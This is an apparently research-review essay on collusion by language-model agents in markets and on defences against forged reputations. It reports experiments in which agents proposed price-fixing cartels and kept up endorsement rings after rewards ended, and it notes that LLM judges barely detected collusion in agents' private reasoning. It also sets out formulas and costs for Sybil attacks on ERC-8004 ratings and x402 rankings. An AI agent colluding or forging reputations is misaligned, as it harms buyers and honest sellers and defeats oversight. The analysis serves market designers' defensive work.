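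The messages leave little doubt that agents proposed to fix prices, but the percentages are harder to interpret. The post gives no competitive price for comparison, so it doesn't show how much buyers lost. The prompts told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made the agents less cautious. Some high scores also went to deals between a buyer and a seller, who are usually just trading when they agree on a price. In one deal, the seller asked for 40 and the buyer bid 64, which put both at the front of the queue, and they traded at 52. This may have shut out their rivals.

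Both studies relied on a language model to judge whether agents were colluding. Agrawal and colleagues had one score the sellers' private reasoning. Riemer and colleagues give reason to distrust that method. They changed a model's prices by adjusting its internal activity, then asked seven language models to look for collusion in its written reasoning. The judges' scores barely correlated with the change (0.025). Prices and messages are therefore safer evidence than an agent's private reasoning, and the same caution applies to the remarks about price wars in the experiments without messages.

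### Collusion that outlasts its reward

In the repeated-game account, agents collude because they benefit from it, so they should stop when they no longer benefit. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with a task that resembles an endorsement ring more than a cartel. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the log was always too long for the 200-character messages they could send. The agents could therefore obey the rules only by rejecting, although accepting usually earned more points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

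One experiment saved 15 histories for each of three models, at the point where a pair of agents had colluded twice, and restarted them under different conditions. When a notice said that rewards had ended, the pairs still colluded in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude at all. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. The agents had learned to collude because it was rewarded, and they continued without the reward because they still had a record of past episodes.

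Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent. Without a reward, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, while the remaining agent still accepted it in 56% to 99% of its decisions. When the reward stayed in place, collusion returned, and in two of the three models it did so faster than between two fresh agents. Gemini pairs with one experienced member colluded within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both members were new. Using newcomers from a different model family didn't prevent collusion.

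This is collusion only in a loose sense, because the agents faced a rule they could not follow and were often right to trust the summary. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty work, the experienced agents rejected nearly all of the faulty work. He also tried two market games, but fresh agents did not start out competing, so he could not use the games to distinguish lasting collusion from ordinary inertia. We therefore don't know whether price cartels persist in the same way. If they do, removing the profit from collusion might prevent new cartels without breaking up old ones.

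### From simulations to open markets

These experiments show that language-model agents can keep prices above the competitive level without instructions to do so, and that many will propose a cartel if they have a private channel. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in an open market. The price experiments had between two and ten participants, all of whom stayed to the end. The goods were identical or nearly so, nobody could enter, and no seller had a reputation to build or lose. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

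Some of these differences probably make the experiments overstate collusion, because real sellers have different costs, customers and instructions, and newcomers can undercut them. Others could make the experiments understate it, because real sellers may deal with one another for years, and one owner may control several of them. The experiments can't show which set of differences matters more.

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, the most realistic of these simulated markets, in which 25 agents from five model families hired one another for real computing tasks, using sealed bids and public payment histories. The study did not measure collusion. It found that agents from the same family wrote similar proposals, and the researchers suggest that shared training creates a form of implicit coordination, though similar wording alone is weak evidence for that.

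There is even less evidence from the field. None of the studies described here documents language-model agents fixing prices in a live market. Keppo and colleagues mention two real deployments, a small shop where Anthropic let its model Claude set prices and Delta Air Lines' use of generative AI for some domestic fares, but as examples of adoption, not collusion. Margins at the German petrol stations rose only if both local rivals had pricing software, which is real-world evidence that similar sellers can be a problem, but the stations used an earlier kind of program.

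In Diagon, when agents couldn't see one another's model family, 86% of trades were between agents from different families, close to the 83% that random matching would produce. When they could, the share fell to 67%. This result comes from a single run, but if buyers in open markets also favour sellers from their own model family, each buyer will choose among sellers that are more alike than the market as a whole.

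## Why game theory sets few limits on collusion

Experiments measure what particular agents did. A market's designer would rather have a bound, meaning a ceiling on what a coalition of a given size can gain, or on the harm it can do, whatever its members try. Let σ be the strategies the designer wants everyone to follow, C a coalition of at most *k* agents, and σ′ any joint plan its members might adopt instead. A ceiling ε on the coalition's gain and a ceiling *r* on each outsider's loss would look like this:

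$$u_C(\sigma'_C,\sigma_{-C}) - u_C(\sigma) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_i(\sigma) - u_i(\sigma'_C,\sigma_{-C}) \le r$$

Here *u* is expected payoff, *i* is anyone outside the coalition, and σ with the subscript −C is what the outsiders do. Computer scientists already use both kinds of cap. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) defines an equilibrium with a cap of ε on a coalition's gain, and *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) defines one with a cap of *r* on everyone else's loss. But markets where either ε or *r* is small are hard to find.

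Sellers can never make more than buyers are willing to pay. If buyers refuse to pay more than 3 cents, the two translators in the earlier example can't make more than 240 cents a week between them. But a cartel that charges 3 cents already makes that much, so a useful bound would have to be lower.

### What equilibrium rules out

The standard test of stability is Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It ignores what players could gain by changing together. In the earlier example, two sellers swap false ratings, each worth 10 cents to the recipient and costing the giver 0.1 cents. If they meet only once, honesty is the only Nash equilibrium, because giving a false rating costs 0.1 cents whatever the other seller does. Yet each would make 9.9 cents if they cheated together.

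When the same sellers meet again and again, there are many more equilibria. Game theorists call the results that describe them folk theorems. In the usual version, the game goes on indefinitely, everyone can see past moves, and players care enough about the future. Any achievable set of payoffs can then be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the worst the others could force on it. (With three or more players, the strongest versions also require that the group can punish one member without punishing the others equally.)

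For our translators, the threat of a price war can support unequal deals as well as many different prices. Suppose they charge 3 cents and one takes 70 of the 100 weekly orders. The other makes only 72 cents a week but will still keep to the deal if its discount factor is above about 0.75. The folk theorems don't predict any of these outcomes, and the competitive price is an equilibrium too. But they give no reason to expect a patient cartel to charge less than buyers can pay.

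### Equilibria that coalitions cannot upset

In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test called strong equilibrium, in which no group of any size can change its strategies together so that every member gains. Often no such equilibrium exists. The one-time exchange of ratings has none, because two honest sellers could both gain by cheating together, and if both cheat, either could save 0.1 cents by accepting a rating without giving one.

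Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a weaker test in 1987, called coalition-proof equilibrium. It counts a joint deviation only if no smaller group of the deviators would want to break away from it. Honesty passes this test in the one-time exchange, because each seller would cheat its partner. But this doesn't rule out collusion if the sellers can make their promises binding. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, could hold a deposit from each seller and return it only after both ratings appear.

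With three or more players, even a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. Suppose three translators divide a 3-cent bonus by majority vote. If they agree on 1 cent each, any two can vote for 1.5 cents each and leave the third with nothing. The excluded translator can then offer one of the pair 1.6 cents to switch sides. Every division can be overturned this way, so coalition-proofness can't identify a stable outcome or limit what the winning pair takes.

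A more modest approach is to guard only against coalitions up to some size. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) uses (*k*,*t*)-robustness, which has two parts. An equilibrium is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can make all its members better off by deviating. It is *t*-immune if no group of up to *t* players can make the others worse off by deviating, whatever their motives.

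For example, suppose three importers share reviews of translators, and each saves 1 cent a week if all are honest. If exactly two sell good reviews to the same bad translator, those two make 2 cents each and the third makes nothing. An importer that tries this alone makes nothing and doesn't harm the others, and if all three try it, nobody makes anything. Honesty is then 1-resilient and 1-immune, but two importers can gain by cheating together, which costs the third 1 cent. Honesty isn't coalition-proof either, because each cheat would drop from 2 cents to 1 by going back to it.

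Abraham and colleagues also define strong *k*-resilience, under which a coalition can't make even one member better off. They wanted to cover cases where one player effectively controls the coalition, as in a Sybil attack. But a designer still has to choose *k*, and nobody can count the members of a hidden coalition. Protection against ten colluding accounts means little if one owner can open 300. The designer also has to know what colluders stand to gain. If the bad translator had offered the two importers only half a cent each, honesty would have been 2-resilient. The market's records might not include the offer.

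### What side payments change

Without side payments, a coalition has to make each member better off, or those who don't benefit will leave. If members can pay each other, the coalition only needs to raise their total payoff, because the winners can compensate the losers.

Suppose a translator auctions its last free slot of the day. A coffee importer values the slot at 10 cents, a tea importer at 8 and a spice importer at 3. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder acting alone can gain by lying about its value. The coffee importer wins and pays 8 cents. But if it pays the tea importer 1 cent to stay away, it wins the slot for 3 cents. After the bribe, the coffee importer is 4 cents better off, the tea importer is 1 cent better off, and the translator receives 5 cents less.

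James Schummer showed in 2000 how hard it is to prevent such bribes. He considered rules that choose an outcome and payments based on people's reported preferences, where each person's payoff is the value of the outcome plus any money received. A rule is bribe-proof if no one can gain by paying one other person to misreport. Under such a rule, no one's payoff can depend on what anyone else reports, provided that the set of possible preferences is connected, so that one can move gradually from any preference to any other, and that either the outcomes are finite in number or the preferences vary smoothly. If the range of possible preferences is also rich enough, the rule must choose the same outcome and payments whatever people report.

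In 2005 Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline reached a similar result for sales in which each buyer's only private information is the value it places on winning. If no coalition can ever raise its combined payoff by colluding, the seller's only option is essentially to offer each buyer a take-it-or-leave-it price fixed in advance. They also showed that auctions can do better if collusion only has to fail with high probability, and only for groups up to a chosen size.

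Fixed prices work well when a translator can serve everyone, but they don't remove the incentive to bribe when there is only one slot. Say the price is 5 cents and the translator draws lots between the two importers willing to pay it, one of coffee and one of tea. On average the coffee importer gains 2.5 cents and the tea importer 1.5. If the coffee importer pays the tea importer 2 cents to stay away, the coffee importer gains 3 cents and the tea importer 2. The translator still receives 5 cents, and the slot goes to the importer that values it most. A rule that forbids every gain from coordination would forbid this bribe, even though nobody loses from it.

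The seller can also join a coalition. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) studies this problem on blockchains, where users bid for space in the next block of transactions and a "miner" chooses which bids to include. Suppose a block has room for three bids, and the top two win and each pay the third-highest bid. If the bids are 10, 8 and 3 cents, the miner collects 6 cents. If the miner persuades the lowest bidder to raise its bid to 7.9 cents, the miner collects 15.8 cents and can share the extra 9.8 with that bidder, who still loses and pays nothing. A translator that runs its own auction could do the same.

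Chung and Shi proved that no useful design avoids this problem under three assumptions:

- The block has room for only a finite number of transactions.
- Each user's private information is a single number, the value of getting its transaction confirmed.
- An unconfirmed bid costs nothing, even if it was fake.

Under these assumptions, if truthful bidding is always best for each user, and the miner and a single user can never raise their combined payoff by deviating, then the mechanism never confirms a transaction or pays the miner, even if it uses randomness. *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design* (2022) specifies that the coalition may see everyone else's bids before it acts and its members can make binding agreements to split the gains. The theorem is therefore about well-informed colluders, and *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Blockchain Transaction Fee Allocation*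 (2022) describes the theorem's setting as one of complete information.

Chung and Shi also propose preventing collusion by making fake bids cost money. On some blockchains a user can't withdraw a bid, so a cheat might have to pay for a fake one if it wins in a later block. They assume the cheat pays a fraction γ of the most the fake bid could cost. For any γ above zero and any chosen number of colluding users, their "burning second-price auction" removes the gain from collusion. It destroys some of the users' payments instead of giving them to the miner, and usually confirms a random selection of the eligible bids. But as γ approaches zero, so does the number of transactions it confirms. This is discouraging for open markets, where a fake customer may cost only a network fee.

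Another option is to limit the harm from collusion instead of the gain. In the slot auction, tea could bid 9.9 cents instead of 8. It would still lose and pay nothing, but coffee would pay almost 2 cents more. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (Zhang, Park and Wu, 2026) proposes a condition called rational-harm proofness, under which a participant or coalition can harm honest participants only if it also harms itself. Coalitions may still gain in ways that don't harm honest participants.

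Even this is hard to achieve. A mechanism run by a single miner can have any three of the following properties, but not all four: truthful bidding is best for users, honest operation is best for the miner, the miner earns something, and the miner and one user can't harm others without losing something themselves. Zhang and colleagues find a randomised mechanism with all four when a committee of at least three miners runs the auction jointly using cryptography. It works only if fewer than half the committee is corrupt, which is hard to check if one owner can hold several seats under different names. Their condition also counts only payoffs inside the auction, so a translator might still accept a small loss there to drive a rival out of business and earn it back later.

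### Paying raters to tell the truth

The results are somewhat better for reviews, because a market can pay raters and base the payment on what other raters report. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) starts with the example of a customer rating a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers, bad ones satisfy 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. The market pays a customer only if her rating matches another customer's, at $1.54 for a matching good rating and $2.62 for a matching bad one. If the other customer is honest, she earns on average $1 more by telling the truth than by lying.

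Customers can earn even more by ignoring the plumber's work. An honest customer expects about $1.40, but if everyone always gives a bad rating, each gets $2.62. To prevent this, Jurca and Faltings compare each rating with several others and pay most when all but one of them agree. Even good plumbers sometimes disappoint, so honest ratings should rarely be unanimous. The method needs at least four ratings, and how well it works depends on who can collude.

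| Who can collude | Side payments | What the best payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater, all following the same plan | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same plan |
| Every rater, with different roles agreed in advance | No | Lying equilibria remain, but none makes every rater better off than honesty |
| Some raters, while the rest are honest | No | Honesty is best for each colluder whatever the other colluders do, if they are no more than half |
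| All but one rater, under a single owner | Yes | Honest ratings earn the owner most |
| Every rater | Yes | Nothing prevents collusion |

The fourth row is encouraging because a single honest rating can be enough to make a Sybil attack on the payment scheme unprofitable, but this protection can be very expensive. In simulations with 5,000 random sets of probabilities, the cost of resisting a single owner rose exponentially once that owner controlled more than half the ratings. For colluders who couldn't pay one another, the cost was almost zero until they made up a third of the raters, then rose steeply. The one-half limit in the third row is a maximum, and in a few of the random cases the payments could resist only smaller groups.

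All these schemes assume that quality stays fixed, that everyone agrees on how common good and bad sellers are, and that raters outside the coalition are honest. The designer also needs to know how many raters are colluding, although Jurca and Faltings expect that a scheme built for a large coalition would in practice deter smaller ones too.

Above all, the designer has to know how much profit a false rating brings outside the scheme. The payments must favor honesty by at least that amount, and they grow in proportion to it. If a false rating brings 10 cents of extra profit, even the simple plumber scheme would cost about 14 cents per honest rating, while the translation being rated costs 1 cent.

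### When one seller stops cooperating

A different kind of bound applies to prices. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) ask what happens to a cartel of AI agents if one seller's owner starts setting prices by hand. They model this owner as using a no-regret strategy, which over many rounds earns the seller on average at least as much as always charging the best single price would have, given what its rivals actually charged.

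In their model, *N* sellers offer the same product at no cost. Prices range from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the highest allowed, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The other agents use strategies that were in equilibrium before the switch and don't choose new ones afterwards. If the seller that switches had been earning no more than the median profit, the average price falls to around

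$$\frac{\ln N + 1}{N}$$

This is about 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. If 0 is the translators' cost of 0.6 cents and 1 is a price of 3 cents, these values correspond to prices of about 1.39 and 0.73 cents.

The reasoning is short. Let *c* be what the seller earned per round before it switched. Because the old strategies were in equilibrium, switching can't earn it more than *c*. But if its rivals all charged more than some price *p* in a large share of rounds, it could have earned more by always charging *p*. They can therefore do so in at most a share *c*/*p* of rounds. Adding this up over all prices limits the average price:

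$$\text{average price} \;\le\; c + \int_c^1 \frac{c}{p}\,dp \;=\; c\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

If ten sellers shared the maximum profit equally, *c* would be 0.1 and the limit would be 0.33. But a seller at or below the median could earn more than an equal share, up to a sixth of the total in a market of ten, which raises the limit to 0.47. With a hundred sellers, the limit rises from 0.06 to about 0.10 for the same reason. The formal theorem gives only the rate at which prices fall as *N* grows, so 0.33 and 0.06 are better read as rough sizes than as guarantees.

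If several sellers switch, the result needs fewer assumptions. With *M* switchers, the long-run price is at most *M*/*e*<sup>*M*−1</sup>, whatever the other sellers do and however profitable the switchers were. This bound is 0.74 for two switchers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. It is the most useful bound for an open market because it doesn't depend on who is in the cartel. But the switchers must be outside the cartel, so five accounts belonging to one cartel member would not count.

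Collina and colleagues also show two ways the bound for a single seller can fail. The price can stay close to 1 if the seller that switches is the most profitable one, or if the other agents notice the switch and choose new strategies in response. In the second case, they could leave the seller that switched most of the sales near the top price instead of starting a price war. Agents built on language models can change strategy in the middle of a market, so the second case may be typical for them.

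### High prices without threats

Regulators may not be able to prevent collusion by banning programs that retaliate against price cuts. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a result by Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Aaron Roth and two colleagues showing that two sellers can keep prices high even if one uses a well-behaved learning program and the other never reacts to its rival.

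The seller that never reacts draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution. Suppose it charges the top price of 1 in 37% of rounds and between 0.37 and 1 in the rest. For any price *p* in that range, its chance of charging more than *p* is 0.37/*p*. The learning program then earns an average of 0.37 per round at any price in the range. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes prices just below 1 the most profitable for the program, so it settles there. The first seller undercuts it in the other 63% of rounds and also earns about 0.37 on average. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, and neither seller can do better by changing its strategy alone.

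Jason Hartline argues that this isn't collusion, because collusion requires at least two parties, each able to refuse. He would allow only programs with a stronger no-regret property, called no-swap-regret, under which a seller also couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. Quanta Magazine reports that he and two students showed that such programs reach competitive prices when they face one another, and designed a way to check for the property without seeing a program's code. The fixed-price-mix seller would fail that check. But enforcing this rule would require a regulator with power over every seller, which an open market lacks. Without one, a ban on threats does not guarantee low prices.

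### Cartels that go bankrupt

Competition might also eliminate colluders by bankrupting them. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents bid for the right to work on a task, pay their bid to the agent that acted before them, and collect any reward the task brings. The system removes agents that run out of money. An appendix covers the case where some agents collude.

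Payments between members don't change a cartel's total wealth, so only its dealings with outsiders matter. Qi and colleagues prove that the whole cartel will eventually go bankrupt if every group of its members that might survive loses money to outsiders on average. A loss for the full cartel isn't enough, because a smaller group may still make a profit. If one of three members loses 3 cents a round to outsiders while the other two together earn 2, the cartel loses 1 cent a round, but the two can continue at a profit after the third goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues note that such a group may become a monopoly.

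The result therefore applies only to cartels that make little money from outsiders. A successful price cartel or ring takes money from its customers, so it won't go bankrupt. An open market also has no one to remove insolvent agents permanently. An agent's owner can refill its wallet or return under a new identity, perhaps because the owner profits from the collusion elsewhere.

### Is collusion too hard to compute?

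Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, argues that collusion is limited because it takes too much computation. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Maymin claims that three tasks a cartel must perform are NP-hard: choosing the most profitable set of prices, telling whether a member has cheated, and finding the best punishment.

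NP-hardness describes the worst case. In his proofs, Maymin constructs markets whose demand encodes a difficult logic puzzle, but two translators who sell one product face nothing like that. His main theorem also assumes that detecting cheats is hard in the situations that actually arise in the market. He acknowledges that this assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP and argues that most markets satisfy it, but his list of the special structures that make detection easy is a conjecture. The theorem therefore doesn't fully support the "if and only if" in the paper's title.

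A more basic problem with the detection argument is that a cartel can detect cheating without solving the puzzle in Maymin's proof, which is to decide whether the quantities sold are consistent with some possible state of demand. Maymin assumes that all firms can see one another's prices after each round, and in his proof every firm is supposed to charge the same price regardless of demand. The cartel therefore only has to check whether anyone charged a different price. Secret discounts do make cheating hard to detect, but that is because firms lack information that a faster computer would not supply.

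A cartel also doesn't need the best possible plan. The rule "charge 3 cents, and drop to 1 if anyone undercuts" takes almost no computation and captures nearly all the profit in the translation market. Maymin himself accepts that patient firms can sustain approximate collusion if they classify behaviour correctly more than half the time, and he expects AI to help them do so. Complexity might still limit cartels whose members sell thousands of products at prices that change with hidden demand, especially if they want the maximum profit. But it offers little protection in a market such as x402, where two translators that have settled on 3 cents can read each other's quotes.

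## What forged endorsements cost

Game theory gives few upper limits on what a coalition can gain, but the cost of forging a reputation is easier to calculate because it depends only on the scoring rule and the cost of each fake record. The attack cost is the least an adversary must spend to move a reputation score to a chosen level. If a better score would bring a bad translator 10 cents of extra profit, forgery is profitable at an attack cost of one cent but not at one dollar.

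### One rating is usually enough

Xiong and colleagues measured this cost for ERC-8004. They collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch on each chain until 13 May 2026. They also collected the files these records pointed to, the network fees and the related x402 payments. They assumed an adversary who can create any number of addresses, pays only network fees, and gets around the ban on rating its own agent by using a new wallet.

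The registry's summary function is a plain average, and one rating can move an average anywhere if the rating can be any size. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, and the attacker wants a mean of τ. A single rating of this value is enough:

$$v^* = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The contract accepts values up to 10<sup>38</sup> in either direction. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero.

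If the reader caps every rating at a maximum $v_{\max}$, the attacker has to submit several top ratings instead. The number it needs, rounded up, is

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{v_{\max}-\tau}\right\rceil$$

A translator with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The number needed grows with the number of existing ratings, so a long record offers some protection, but few agents have one. Rated agents on Base had 4.3 ratings on average. Among ratings that seemed to be on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

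The median attack therefore cost one network fee, which was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues also looked at agents on Base with at least one x402 payment that they could trace to that agent alone. The median agent in this group had a total recorded income of 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of the attack. The study did not measure how much a better score would add to an agent's income, but the attack would pay for itself even if it raised profit by only 1% of that 70 cents.

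Using the median rating instead of the mean would stop a single extreme rating from mattering, so an attacker would have to submit about as many ratings as the honest raters did. With four or five honest ratings, the attack would still cost less than two cents on Base.

Counting customers doesn't solve the problem either, because a seller can pay itself from wallets it owns and lose only the fees. Ramji and colleagues estimate that reaching the top 25 in a ranking of x402 sellers by usage would cost $310, and reaching first place would cost $217,539. The larger figure assumes 12.8 million fees, though the data include only 136,646 buyers. The paper defines the ranking by distinct buyers, and under that definition an attacker could overtake any seller with at most 136,647 fake buyers, for about $2,300 in fees.

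A market could accept ratings only from customers who prove they paid, but almost no ratings now include such proof. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of raters had never made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. The registry doesn't check the few proofs that raters do attach, so readers can't rely on them. Even a genuine proof shows only that money moved, possibly between two wallets with the same owner.

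### Raters with a common funder

Xiong and colleagues estimated how many raters were fake by tracing where each rating address got its first funds. A new address can't pay fees until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. If the sender was also a rater, the researchers traced the sender's first funder, and so on back to the origin. They flagged raters that shared an origin, even when the raters were on different chains.

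| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The test ignores funders that are smart contracts, but the study doesn't mention excluding cryptocurrency exchanges. Exchanges often send withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who bought their first ether from the same exchange could be grouped together. The percentages therefore show how many raters shared a funder, which doesn't prove that they shared an owner.

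The raters' behaviour is better evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Unrelated customers of an exchange would be unlikely to do that. The funding test also misses some groups. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a perfect score. After that, 79 of them made no further transactions. The test would leave these wallets out because their money came through a contract.

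The raters' motives are less clear. Some agents had ratings from both flagged and unflagged raters, so the researchers could compare their scores with and without the flagged ratings. On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points, as one would expect if sellers were buying praise. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Flagged raters on Base had also rated nearly all of the 11,800 rated agents whose registry entries didn't point to a registration file. Nobody gains much by praising an empty entry, so much of this activity may be automated filler. The study is strong evidence that forgery is cheap, but weaker evidence that sellers on these chains already profit from it.

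### Copying the whole market

A better formula for combining ratings would not remove the problem. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof unless it is trivial. A reputation function takes the network of who endorsed whom and gives every participant a score. It is trivial if everyone always gets the same score, and Sybil-proof if nobody can do better by adding fake identities. As the computer scientist Traupman explains, it is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged, which means that scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements, not on who made them.

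The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose a translator ranks below some of its rivals. It creates a fake participant for every real one and forges endorsements among the fakes that exactly match the real endorsements. The market now contains two identical networks, so a symmetric function must give each fake the same score as its original. The translator therefore owns a fake that ties for the highest score, although it has done no work.

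In practice, an attacker rarely has to copy so much. The theorem covers averages, medians and customer counts computed over all participants, and also scores that give more weight to endorsements from highly rated participants.

The theorem does not cover functions that treat participants differently. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) credits Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. One way to break the symmetry is to calculate scores separately for each buyer, starting from the sellers that buyer has already paid. The copied market is then useless because no chain of payments connects it to the importer.

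### Scores that start from one buyer

Ramji and colleagues built such a system, called Anduin, at the payments company Circle. It uses a graph of payments instead of ratings. Each buyer and seller is a point, and a line joins each buyer to every seller it has paid in the past 90 days. Each line is weighted by the amount paid.

Suppose the importer's agent has paid a customs-data service $4 and now needs a translator. Anduin looks for routes of three steps: from the importer to a seller it has paid, from that seller to another of the seller's customers, and from that customer to a translator the importer has never used. Say one other customer has paid the customs-data service $8 and the translator $8, and a second has paid each of them $1. Two routes then link the importer to the translator.

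Anduin turns these routes into a score by treating each line as a pipe whose capacity is its weight. The score is the maximum flow, the most that could run from the importer to the translator through all the pipes at once. Here it is $4, because both routes begin with the same $4 pipe.

Now suppose the translator is a fraud and its only customers are fakes that it owns. Let *b* be the buyer, *p*\* the fraudulent seller, *K*(*b*) the set of sellers that *b* has paid, *w*(*b*,*p*) the amount *b* has paid seller *p*, and *m* the total that the fakes pay to the sellers in *K*(*b*). Then

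$$\Pi_{\text{flow}}(b,p^*) \;\le\; \min\Big(m,\ \sum_{p\in K(b)} w(b,p)\Big)$$

Both limits hold because a flow can't exceed the combined capacity of any set of pipes it must pass through. Every route to the fraud runs through a payment from a fake customer to a seller the importer uses. These payments add up to *m*, and dividing *m* among more fake customers doesn't change the total. Every route also begins with one of the importer's own payments, which nobody else can forge, so the score can't exceed what the importer has spent.

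Many good sellers reach the limit set by the buyer's spending and tie, as happened for 78% of the buyers in the test. Ramji and colleagues therefore propose two looser versions. The summed version lets each fellow customer use the importer's $4 pipe separately, which gives $4 + $1 = $5 in the example. The amplified version widens the pipe to $4 for each fellow customer and lets them share the total, which gives $8. The buyer's spending doesn't cap the score in either version, but a fraud's score still can't exceed *m*.

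### What it costs to fool Anduin

The test used 813 x402 buyers that paid an established seller for the first time in the 30 days after 21 June 2026. Ramji and colleagues used earlier payments to rank sellers by each method, then checked how often the seller each buyer chose came first. They then added a fraudulent seller with unlimited fake customers and calculated the minimum it would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers. These buyers had spent $41,331 in total over the previous 90 days.

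| Method | Chosen seller ranked first | Cost to rank first for all | Share of buyers' spending | Cost to reach top 25 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by fellow customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | 0.0% | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% | $554 |

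Counting fellow customers is a form of collaborative filtering, the technique behind "customers who bought this also bought" suggestions. It predicts purchases about as well as amplified flow but is 23 times cheaper to manipulate. A fake customer only has to make one tiny payment to a seller the buyer uses and another to the fraudulent seller. Under amplified flow, the payment to the honest seller must be as large as the score it creates, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

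The 20% figure is an average over buyers who had spent very different amounts. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and it would cost a fraud about $290, or 2.3% of that amount, to rank first for that buyer alone. A seller that took the money and delivered nothing would break even after about $290 in sales to that buyer. Reaching the top 25 costs much less than ranking first, so an agent that compares several highly ranked sellers is easier for a fraud to reach than one that always takes the first.

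The calculation also treats every payment to an honest seller as a complete loss. An attacker that can use or resell the customs data it buys loses less. But even the lower figures are far above the median cost of buying a good score on ERC-8004, which is less than six cents on all three blockchains.

Anduin cannot help a buyer with no history, because it has no payments to start from. A new seller has no score until a fellow customer tries it. These limits matter in a market where most buyers soon disappear.

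### Limiting losses instead of ranking sellers

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses the same mathematics to limit how much money buyers can lose. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if paths of trust from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity to cover it. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the work. A good report frees it and adds direct trust equal to the payment, while a bad report destroys it.

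At any moment, honest buyers can lose at most the total trust that honest agents have extended to dishonest ones. Fake identities don't raise this limit. The researchers tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fakes and compared it with two simple policies that let buyers spend more on a seller as the number or value of its good reports rose. Under both policies, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes, while under AgentValve it didn't change. The researchers kept honest agents' trust in the fakes fixed throughout, so the test confirms that the software stays within the proven limit but doesn't show how much trust real buyers would give to frauds.

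The limit also applies only at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system restores the capacity, and the same seller can cheat again. AgentValve is also expensive for small purchases. Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents at the Ethereum prices that Zhang and colleagues use, while the median x402 payment is one cent. Anduin doesn't require agents to change how they pay.

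*MeritRank*, a reputation scheme by Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse for blockchain communities, is also designed for Sybil tolerance. This means accepting that fake identities will exist and trying to limit what they can achieve.

### When a trusted seller joins the ring

The guarantee that a fraud must spend *m* to get a score of *m* assumes, as Ramji and colleagues state, that the adversary controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. This is reasonable for an attacker who has only fake identities, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover a ring that includes a real, established seller.

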